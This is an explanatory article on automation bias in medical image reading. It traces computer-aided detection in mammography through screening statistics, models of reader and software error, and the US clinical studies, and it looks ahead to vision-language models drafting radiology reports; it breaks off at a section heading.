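# Automation bias when vision-language models read medical images for clinicians and laypeople

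## How medical images are read with computer help

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output more than its accuracy warrants. In medical imaging, the output may be a mark on an X-ray, a score, a written sentence, or no finding at all. The person reading the image may then overlook a visible disease or report one that is not there. The longest record of this comes from breast screening, where clinics began using computer-aided detection (CAD) in the late 1990s. This software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and it sometimes made readers less accurate than they were without it. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, can now draft reports for radiologists and explain scans to patients. They have little in common with CAD technically, but the people using them face much the same problem of deciding whether to believe the output.

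### Reading a mammogram and writing a report

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, one from above and one from the side at an angle. The women have no symptoms, and the reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. About 1.2 million women a year attend screening in England. This produces nearly 5 million images, which are read at least 10 million times in total, according to PHE Screening's *Meeting the challenge of 10 million annual breast screening x-rays* (2016).

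In double reading, two people read each mammogram. This is the standard in Europe, while single reading is the norm in the United States (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). In the Scottish service examined in that paper, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can choose to see it, and a third reader, called the arbiter, settles disagreements. Over 83,265 examinations, the service recalled 4.4% of women and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screens, the second reader added 82 cancers to the 616 found by the first, but also added 530 false alarms.

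American readers record their conclusion on a fixed scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sets out these assessments:

| Assessment | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete ("category 0" in many studies) | not applicable | more images, or comparison with earlier ones |
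| 1, negative | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 2, benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3, probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | a new look after six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4, suspicious | 2% to under 95% | tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | tissue diagnosis |
| 6, cancer already proven by biopsy | not applicable | treatment |

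A reader who moves a case one step down this scale, from 4 to 3, replaces a biopsy with a wait of several months.

Most other imaging ends in a written report rather than a choice from a list. For a chest X-ray or a CT scan, the radiologist reads the referring clinician's question, goes through the images, compares them with earlier ones and takes any necessary measurements. The radiologist then dictates the findings and an "impression" (a short statement of what the findings mean), corrects the text and signs it. Errors in such a report are harder to count than wrong recalls. A sentence can be partly right, with the correct disease but the wrong side, or the correct nodule but the wrong size. If a sentence is missing, nothing in the report shows that it was left out.

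### Counting right and wrong answers

American benchmarks give a convenient example. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 458,175 screens with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Radiologists recalled 8.3% of the women, found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 screens and missed 0.8. In whole numbers, 1,000 screened women look like this:

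| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 77 | 83 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 916 | 917 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of women who have the disease, here 7 in 1,000, or 0.7%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, here 6 of 7, or 86% (87.4% before the counts were rounded). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, here 916 of 993, or 92%. Even at this level of skill, about 13 in 14 recalls are false alarms because cancer is so rare. The one missed cancer is found only later, which is why Onega and colleagues required twelve months of follow-up for every screen.

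A reader can always find more cancers by recalling more women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled, at every possible recall threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table above holds 7 × 993 = 6,951 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the woman with cancer was rated higher in about 6,256 of them. The AUC allows a fair comparison between readers with different recall thresholds. But if a computer aid makes a reader recall more women without improving the reader's ability to tell which ones have cancer, the AUC can stay the same even though sensitivity and specificity both change.

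Low prevalence also makes experiments hard to run. To collect 60 cancers at 7 per 1,000, a researcher would need about 8,600 ordinary screens, and every participant would have to read them all. Researchers therefore build enriched test sets, which contain far more disease or far more computer errors than clinical practice does. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes two such sets. A British trial of CAD used 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Alberdi and colleagues' own follow-up used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, chosen so that the software had missed 20 of the 30.

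Sensitivity and specificity can still be calculated in such a set, since each uses only one column of the table. But readers encounter unmarked cancers far more often than they would at the prevalence in the table. Earlier research had put that software's sensitivity as high as 90%, which at that prevalence means about one unmarked cancer per 1,400 women. In the follow-up, the software left a cancer unmarked in one of every three cases. An enriched set can therefore show what readers do when the software fails, but it is a poor guide to how often patients are harmed.

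### Marks, scores and sentences

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, a laser scanner turned the film into a digital image, which two algorithms searched in parallel. One looked for calcifications, tiny calcium deposits, which it identified as three or more spots above a set brightness. The other looked for masses, larger objects with lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred cases, and it took about six minutes to process the four views.

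The output was a set of symbols. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* describes a later version of the same product, which put a triangle on calcifications, an asterisk on a mass and a cross where it found both. The reader still had to decide whether a marked spot was cancer. By 2010 American radiologists used CAD for about 74% of mammogram readings, and commercial systems produced on average one to two false marks per case, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. At that rate, the 1,000 women in the table, who had seven cancers among them, would get between 1,000 and 2,000 false marks.

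Deep-learning detectors came next. This software learns which patterns go with cancer from a large number of images, rather than from rules about bright spots written by developers. One commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT, was trained on about 170,000 mammograms. It outlines a suspicious area and gives it a score from 0 to 100%, with a higher score meaning that cancer is more likely. Scores under 10% appear only as "low", without a separate result (*Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*), so whether the reader sees a separate result depends partly on a cut-off that somebody chose.

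A VLM can draft a report in prose, answer questions about the image and add a rationale explaining its suggestions. CAD left a healthy-looking lung or breast unmarked, but a VLM's draft may state that nothing is wrong there. A draft that omits a finding also reads as smoothly as a complete one. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites Flamingo-CXR, an early chest X-ray system whose drafts experts rated as clinically acceptable under constrained conditions.

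Radiologists can use VLMs for such drafts and for summaries of a patient's earlier scans. Clinicians in other fields, who order images but have less training in reading them, can ask a general-purpose chatbot what an image shows. Patients can do the same at home with a scan or a photograph of their skin. These users differ most in how well they can check the output. A radiologist can compare every sentence of a draft with the image, which a patient usually cannot do.

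### Where the computer comes in

The same software can affect a reader differently depending on when its output appears. CAD marks are meant to appear after the radiologist has finished the initial reading, and the FDA approval covers that use. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the routine: the reader interprets the mammogram as usual, switches on the marks, checks for anything overlooked, and revises the first assessment if appropriate. Readers who follow this order form an opinion before they see the computer's output. Not everyone followed it, and the 2005 investigation found some evidence that harmful effects arose where readers used the tool in ways its developers had not intended.

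A simpler arrangement puts marks or scores alongside the image from the start. It saves a step, and it removes the independent first look.

Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them. In hospitals, it can move urgent scans up the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites one deployment for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) in which the mean time to a report on positive scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. In breast screening, new Italian guidelines call for AI to choose which mammograms go to one radiologist and which to two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, are more cautious. They suggest AI support for double reading but advise against replacing double reading with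 a single reader and AI. They grade the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

A VLM can draft the report first, and the radiologist then edits and signs it. CAD was supposed to work in the opposite order, with the radiologist reading the image before seeing the computer's output.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots respond to automated advice. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots fly scenarios that contained opportunities for automation-related errors. They used the term for the errors people make when they rely on a computer's cue as a rule of thumb instead of searching carefully themselves.

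Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error in reading medical images. An omission error occurs when a reader misses a disease because the computer did not point to it, such as failing to recall a woman for more tests because computer-aided detection (CAD) left her cancer unmarked. A commission error occurs when a reader reports or acts on something wrong because the computer suggested it, such as recalling a woman because CAD marked a harmless shadow.

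*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that shows both. Eighty students did a simplified flight task in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

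On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. Because both groups faced identical events, the aid must account for the difference. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer right on the twelve where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall scores once it failed on roughly one event in five. So an aid can cause automation bias and still raise the average score, and that average can hide the bias completely.

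The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Apparently, people can underestimate a computer's reliability and still rely on it too heavily when making decisions. It is less clear how far this applies to radiology, because the students had a simple task and could resolve any doubt by glancing at their instruments. No such instrument exists for a mammogram.

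Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, in which an operator checks a system too little, typically because it has run well so far. Complacency can produce omission errors, and Skitka's results fit that account. But automation bias also covers the reader who examines the image carefully, sees evidence against the computer's suggestion and follows the suggestion anyway.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number or opinion on later judgement, whether it comes from a person or a computer. In the Scottish screening data, second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did. de Vries and colleagues could not tell which second readers had opened the first reader's opinion, so the influence is a plausible inference. Anchoring on a computer's opinion is one way automation bias arises. CAD marks that appear after the reader has looked at the image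 cannot anchor the first impression, but a draft report can shape it before the radiologist has looked properly.

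## Why a reader with a good aid can do worse

The argument for CAD was that if readers examine the mammogram first, switch on the marks afterwards and never drop a finding because it has no mark, the software can only add to the cancers they would have found anyway. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) expressed this argument as a reliability model of the kind engineers use for systems with a backup component, but they doubted that its assumptions would hold.

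In that model, the reader and the software search in parallel, so a cancer is missed at the search stage only if both overlook it. The reader alone then judges whatever either has found. But readers may search differently when they know marks are coming, or judge a spot differently because it has a mark. Searching and judging may not be separate steps for the reader, in which case nobody can measure an error rate for each.

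### Reader and software as one system

Strigini and colleagues therefore proposed a looser model. It covers only women who have cancer, and it splits them by what the software did:

P(miss) = P(marked) × P(miss given marked) + P(not marked) × P(miss given not marked)

The model includes no assumption about how the output affects the reader. It applies equally well to a VLM's draft report if "marked" is replaced with "the draft mentions the finding".

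Suppose software marks 90 of a hypothetical 100 cancers. Without it, a reader misses 11 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10, for a total of 15. With it, the reader misses only 9 of the 90. The total falls to 14 if the reader now misses 5 of the 10 unmarked cancers, but rises to 17 if the reader misses 8. The software's benefit on the cancers it marks is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on how often readers miss the ones it leaves unmarked. The software can do little to help readers find those, so any change in how often they miss them is likely to be an increase.

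Strigini and colleagues worked through a fuller example. They made up the figures, but considered the orders of magnitude realistic:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Software leaves unmarked | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, if marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses, if unmarked | 18% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 cancers, this software leaves 104 unmarked and the reader misses 189. Suppose the developers can make the software ten times less likely to miss either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving it on the easy ones cuts the unmarked cancers to 47, but the reader still misses 187. If they improve it on the difficult ones instead, 67 cancers go unmarked but the reader misses only 171. Developers who tested the software alone would therefore choose the upgrade that helps the reader less. The absence of a mark raises the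 reader's miss rate by 4 percentage points on easy cancers and by 50 on difficult ones, so better marking helps the reader more on the difficult ones. Even with perfect software, this reader would miss 166 cancers, because some marked cancers still look harmless.

A gap of 50 points does not prove that readers missed cancers because the software failed to mark them, since both may miss a cancer because it is faint. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how often readers miss the same cancers unaided.

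### Errors that reader and software share

A second opinion helps only where it differs from the first. Suppose a reader and a program each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are unrelated, they miss about 4 of the same cancers, and the program marks the other 16 or so that the reader missed. If they miss the same 20, the program marks none of the cancers the reader missed. The covariance of their errors measures this overlap as the share of cancers that both miss, minus the share that both would miss if their errors were unrelated. It is zero in the first case and 16 percentage points in the second.

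Readers who work independently can still make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, presumably because some inputs were hard for every programmer. Readers can also lose their independence when one sees the other's answer. In 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in the same paper, a language model listed all the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

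In the British mammography CAD trial, the software tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's 60 cancers and classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the 50 readers missed it unaided. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones (27%). For 44 of the readers, unaided sensitivity was 90% on the easy cancers and 29% on the difficult ones. The readers' drop follows largely from how the analysis defined difficulty, but the software's does not. At these rates, one of those readers and the software would both miss about 14% of the cancers, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

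Deep-learning detectors may overlap less with their readers in the cancers they miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers that AI missed and 21 mm for those that human readers missed, which suggests that they have different weaknesses. But the sample excluded cancers that both missed, so it cannot show how common those are.

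Theorists have since shown limits to what two parties can gain by combining their judgments. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold for the correlation between their errors. Above it, no rule for combining their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two. In the paper's example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably cannot do better together than alone if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but could at 0.4. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not naturally meet similar conditions in forecasting tests, and that instructing them to make different errors from people had limited effect. A reader whose opinion shifts on seeing the computer's output increases the overlap between their errors.

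Software developers could therefore aim for programs that make different errors from readers, as well as fewer. Strigini and colleagues point out that a program could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers that readers find hardest, even if much worse at detecting most others.

### The gain needed to break even

If an aid makes readers worse at finding the cancers it misses, they have to get better at finding the rest for overall sensitivity to stay the same. Suppose sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the software misses, a figure from one of the experiments with wrong computer advice described later. If the software misses a share m of all cancers, this lowers overall sensitivity by 32m points. To make up for this, readers' sensitivity on the remaining share, 1 − m, must rise by 32m/(1 − m) points.

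| Share of cancers the software misses | Cancers lost per 100 | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 | 8.0 points |
| 30% | 9.6 | 13.7 points |

The needed gain rises faster than the software's miss rate, m, because a higher miss rate both increases the losses and shrinks the group that can offset them. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* gives sensitivities between 77% and 92% for one commercial detector at two of its thresholds. These correspond to an m between 8% and 23% and a needed gain between about 3 and 10 points.

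Readers may have little to gain from the aid. Most readers in the British trial already found about 90% of the easy cancers unaided, and those made up most of the cancers the software marked. A reader who finds 90% of the marked cancers unaided can gain at most 10 percentage points, which could never offset the loss at a miss rate of 30%.

This calculation illustrates the logic and is not a forecast. The 32-point drop comes from a single experiment and could be much smaller in routine work. It may also change as the software improves, since readers who notice the improvement may become less attentive. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which an aid can make more or less frequent.

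Even if CAD made no difference on average, some women could fare better and others worse. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a possible transfer of risk from some patients to others, which an average can conceal. The original British trial found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity. A reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 points on easy cancers and lowered that of the 6 most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on difficult ones. They chose the cutoff between these groups after looking at the data, and one group was tiny, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight. The model would predict effects in opposite directions when reader and software find the same cancers difficult.

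### When trusting an unmarked image is rational

None of this means that readers should ignore the absence of a mark. Take 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. (Five cancers per 1,000 is at the low end of the detection rates in recent European programmes that *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports.)

| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
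|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |
| Not marked | 5 | 8,955 | 0.06% |

Before the software runs, each woman's chance of cancer is 0.5%. If the software marks nothing on her images, the chance falls to about 0.06%, or one in 1,800. A reader with limited time therefore has good reason to give less of it to unmarked images.

With older CAD, a missing mark could be more informative than a mark. Suppose the software marked something on 70% of healthy mammograms, which is plausible given its one to two false marks per case. With 90% sensitivity, a mark would raise the chance of cancer only from 0.5% to 0.64%, while no mark would lower it to 0.17%. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made this point about their own results and allowed that readers who used missing marks as evidence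 might have been acting rationally.

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is not acting because there is no warning. Either can be the right response, depending on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of error does. An omission error alone therefore does not prove that the reader's strategy was bad. A reader who sensibly relies on the absence of marks will miss some cancers but may use the time saved to find more elsewhere.

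Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that relying on a computer's output counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against it. That evidence might be another instrument for a pilot, and for a mammogram reader it is the cancer visible on the image. If no reader could have seen the cancer, the aid's failure to mark it did not mislead anyone.

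For an aid to make a reader worse, the reader must also give its output more weight than it deserves in that case, which can happen when the reader relies on the aid's average accuracy. Suppose a reader notices a faint density and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. If the software finds 90% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women unmarked, the lack of a mark lowers that chance to 1.2%. On the BI-RADS scale, that would move the case from biopsy to watchful waiting. But suppose a cancer this faint is as hard to detect as the difficult ones in the British trial, of which the software marked only 27%. With the same specificity, the chance falls only to 8.3%, so a biopsy is still warranted, and a reader who used the 90% sensitivity would be wrong to forgo it.

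*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which people treat their own information and the computer's as independent when the two overlap. The computer's help can then make their decisions worse. A reader who sees no cancer and gets no mark from the computer may feel doubly reassured, even though both could have missed the same cancer because it is hard to see.

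In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues give another explanation for overreliance, base-rate neglect, in which people forget how rare a condition is. This could explain commission errors, since a reader who forgets that cancer is rare will think a mark means a far higher chance of cancer than 4.3%. It does not explain omission errors, because a reader who started from even odds would still put the chance of cancer at 10% after seeing no mark, and would be much too cautious.

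In practice, evidence for bias has to come from comparing how readers interpret the same images with and without the aid. Lower sensitivity with the aid is not enough if specificity has risen, because the reader may have accepted a reasonable trade-off. But extra information should not make decisions worse on balance if the reader weighs it correctly and using it takes no time or attention. If decisions do get worse on balance, the reader is either using the aid's output badly or spending too much time or attention on it.

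### Why experience corrects little

Readers get few chances to learn an aid's weaknesses by using it. At the rates above, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women and 90% sensitivity, the software misses one cancer in every 2,000 examinations. A reader who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see two or three such cases.

Readers would also not recognise all of the software's misses. If the reader misses the cancer too, the woman goes home with a normal result. The reader learns of the error only if the cancer appears later, someone goes back to the earlier images, and the finding is passed on. Readers notice a software miss at once only when they catch the cancer themselves. In their chapter on CAD, Alberdi and colleagues observe that experience therefore teaches readers about the software's failures mainly in situations where they need its help less.

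Readers get constant evidence that an unmarked image is safe. In the example above, there are nearly 1,800 healthy unmarked mammograms for each unmarked one with cancer. False marks turn up every day and are often easy to dismiss, so a reader can come to distrust the marks and still rely on their absence.

Readers can fail to notice even a large rise in the software's failures. In the 2004 follow-up by Alberdi and colleagues, the software missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with around 30% in the British trial, in which all the readers had taken part. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. Ten replies are too few for a reliable percentage, but they came from working screening readers who had just seen all of those misses.

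### Searching less and judging differently

A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided it was harmless. The recall decision is the same in both cases.

In a shortened search, the reader stops too soon or skips part of the image. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* defines a search error as one in which the eyes fail to settle on the critical region, and lists rare targets among the causes. In one experiment it cites, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. An image that the aid leaves unmarked may have a similar effect, because the reader has even less reason to expect a cancer there.

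Readers can also search less thoroughly even when they don't trust the software. Every false mark takes time to check, and Alberdi and colleagues argue that this can overload readers and leave them too little attention for the rest of the image. A cluster of obviously false marks may also lead a reader to dismiss a correct one among them, which would raise the miss rate on cancers the aid has marked.

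In reinterpretation, the reader has already seen the abnormality and takes the absence of a mark from the software as a sign that it is benign. The software's labelling included an instruction not to drop a finding for that reason. The CAD chapter by Alberdi and colleagues cites observations of readers who did use a missing mark as a reason not to recall. It also quotes a reader who would "probably let it go" if the software had not marked it, but would probably recall the woman if it had.

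A reader can do something similar without ever changing a decision. Someone reading alone might recall a woman with a borderline shadow to be safe. The same reader, knowing that the software's marks are about to appear, may enter "no recall" and wait to see whether it marks the shadow. If it does not, the decision stands. The reader has followed the prescribed order but has required stronger evidence for recall than when reading alone. This can be reasonable, because a screening service can recall only so many women, so if the marks add recalls, readers have to be stricter elsewhere.

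Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar division on ethical grounds. They call it weak automation bias when people do not consult easily available evidence, and associate this with negligence. They call it strong automation bias when people know of the evidence but follow the computer anyway, and associate this with undue deference. The division suits a cockpit better than a reading room, where a faint shadow may be open to interpretation and a reader who defers to the software on it may simply be unsure.

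Researchers cannot distinguish the two mechanisms from recall decisions alone, so some also track readers' eye movements in experiments with wrong advice. A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing for the other. Making readers record an opinion before the marks appear should protect the first search, but they could still hold back a recall until they have seen the marks. Alberdi and colleagues add that the extra step could increase time pressure and so shorten the first search.

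## What happened when screening programmes adopted computer aids

American clinics adopted CAD before anyone had measured these effects in routine screening. The evidence for the FDA's 1998 approval came from selected cases, in which researchers counted how often the software marked a known cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a 2000 study in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could supposedly have cut those misses by 77%. Such an estimate counts every missed cancer the software marks as a cancer found, whether or not the radiologist would have acted on the mark.

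### Payment and the first clinical results

In 2001, radiologists in the United States read fewer than 5% of screening mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD). The next year Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and use spread quickly. By 2012, 83% of the screening mammograms in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, were digital images read with CAD. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, later reported that radiologists used CAD for over 90% of all US mammograms. By then Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, a total of over $400 million a year. Clinics received the money whether or not CAD changed the radiologist's reading.

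An early result from a working clinic was encouraging. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on screening 12,860 women in Texas. They recorded a decision on each mammogram before and after seeing the computer's marks. They found 41 cancers without the marks and eight more with them, a gain of 19.5%. Their recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and they dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

This sequential design compares two decisions about the same woman, so differences between patients or radiologists cannot distort the comparison. But it treats the first look as unaided reading, and a radiologist who knows that marks are coming may look less carefully. If Freer and Ulissey would have found 45 cancers without the software, the true gain was four, not the eight the study reported. If they would have found 50, they found one fewer with the software, even though the study reported a gain.

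The design also makes omission errors unlikely. The software failed to mark nine of the 49 cancers, but the radiologists had recorded all nine before they saw the marks.

### Clinics before and after they installed CAD

To find out whether CAD changes the whole reading, researchers need to compare it with readings by people who do not have CAD. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a large comparison of this kind, published in 2007. His team used consortium records of 429,345 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. They linked the records to cancer registries so they could also count cancers found within a year of a negative screen. Seven facilities installed CAD during the study, and all seven used the ImageChecker.

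| | 36 facilities that never used CAD | 7 facilities before CAD | The same 7 after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After installing CAD, the seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and performed about three more biopsies per 1,000, a 19.7% increase in the biopsy rate. They found almost no more cancers. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer, so chance could easily explain the rise. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. That estimate roughly matches the figures if the rise in sensitivity was real, but if it was due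 to chance, the extra recalls led to no additional cancers being found.

The mix of cancers that radiologists found also changed. After the facilities installed CAD, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 28% to 37% of all the cancers they found. DCIS consists of abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, and some cases would never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%, a change well within the range of chance. Fenton's team suggested that the shift came from the software's tendency to mark calcifications, which often accompany DCIS.

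Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. Given random pairs of one patient with cancer and one without, radiologists would rank about 13% of the pairs wrongly with CAD and 8% without it. A change in the recall threshold alone would not explain this difference.

A before-and-after comparison can mix the effect of CAD with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The seven facilities started with a lower recall rate than the others, so some drift towards the average was likely even without the software. But their rate rose to 13.2%, above the average of 11.2%, which drift alone would not explain.

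*Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports other objections from critics: only 7% of the mammograms had been read with CAD, different radiologists had read with and without it, and those who used it had little practice, averaging 821 CAD readings each. Fenton's team had partly addressed the last point by leaving out the first three months of CAD use at each facility, which hardly changed the results. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Ferris Hall called the study the most comprehensive to date and its results surprising and disappointing.

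Fenton's next study, in 2011, covered 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had used CAD for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at the facilities that adopted CAD fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. Recalls rose by five per 1,000 women, compared with 31 in the first study. This larger study, with longer use of CAD, found much less harm than the first but still no benefit. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that Fenton's team worried CAD might have little or no effect on deaths, which may depend on finding invasive cancer earlier.

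### The same radiologists with and without CAD

A 2015 study repeated the comparison with digital mammograms and radiologists who had used CAD for years. It used the consortium's records of 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists had read 495,818 of these examinations with CAD and the rest without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD they again found more DCIS, 1.2 cases per 1,000 compared with 0.9, but their detection rate for invasive cancer was no higher. The results held when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the software.

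Of the women whose radiologists used CAD, 73% had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of the women whose radiologists did not. Cancers are easier to see after two years of growth than after one, so the radiologists working without CAD probably had an easier task. The researchers adjusted for this difference and for age, ethnicity and registry. But the records lacked breast density, which affects how visible a cancer is, for 40% of the examinations without CAD and 14% of those with it.

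The radiologists also differed. Eighty-two always used CAD and 82 never did, and either group might have had more of the better readers. The other 107 read both with and without it, typically because only some of their sites had the software. Comparing each of these radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes lasting differences in skill and comes closest to a test for automation bias.

These 107 radiologists had a sensitivity of 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53. The odds are the number of cancers found for each one missed, or about 8.6 at 89.6% sensitivity. An odds ratio of 0.53 lowers this to 4.6, a sensitivity of about 82%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.29 to 0.97. From the same starting figure, sensitivity with CAD could be anywhere from 71%, a very large loss, to 89%, almost no loss.

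The range is so wide because the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole group without CAD, about 226 had it and the radiologists missed about 24. Fourteen more misses would have erased the difference. This was also one of several comparisons the researchers ran, and they advised caution in interpreting it.

Even a real drop in sensitivity would not prove automation bias, because the same radiologists also had higher specificity with CAD (90.7% compared with 89.6%). If five in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, these figures would mean 11 fewer false alarms and 0.3 more missed cancers per 1,000 women, which some screening services might accept. However, a separate analysis of 135 radiologists found lower accuracy with CAD along the whole ROC curve (0.84 compared with 0.88 on a measure similar to the AUC), with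 no gain in specificity to make up for it. But that analysis compared different radiologists as well as the same radiologists with and without CAD.

Differences in patients and workplaces could still confound the within-radiologist comparison. A radiologist might use CAD at a busy clinic and work without it at a quieter one, or save it for harder images. The study also gives no separate results for the cancers that CAD left unmarked, so we can't tell whether those were the ones radiologists missed. The result fits the theory that readers rely on the absence of marks, but it also fits several other explanations. It is still the best evidence from ordinary practice that CAD may have made individual radiologists worse.

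### The case for CAD

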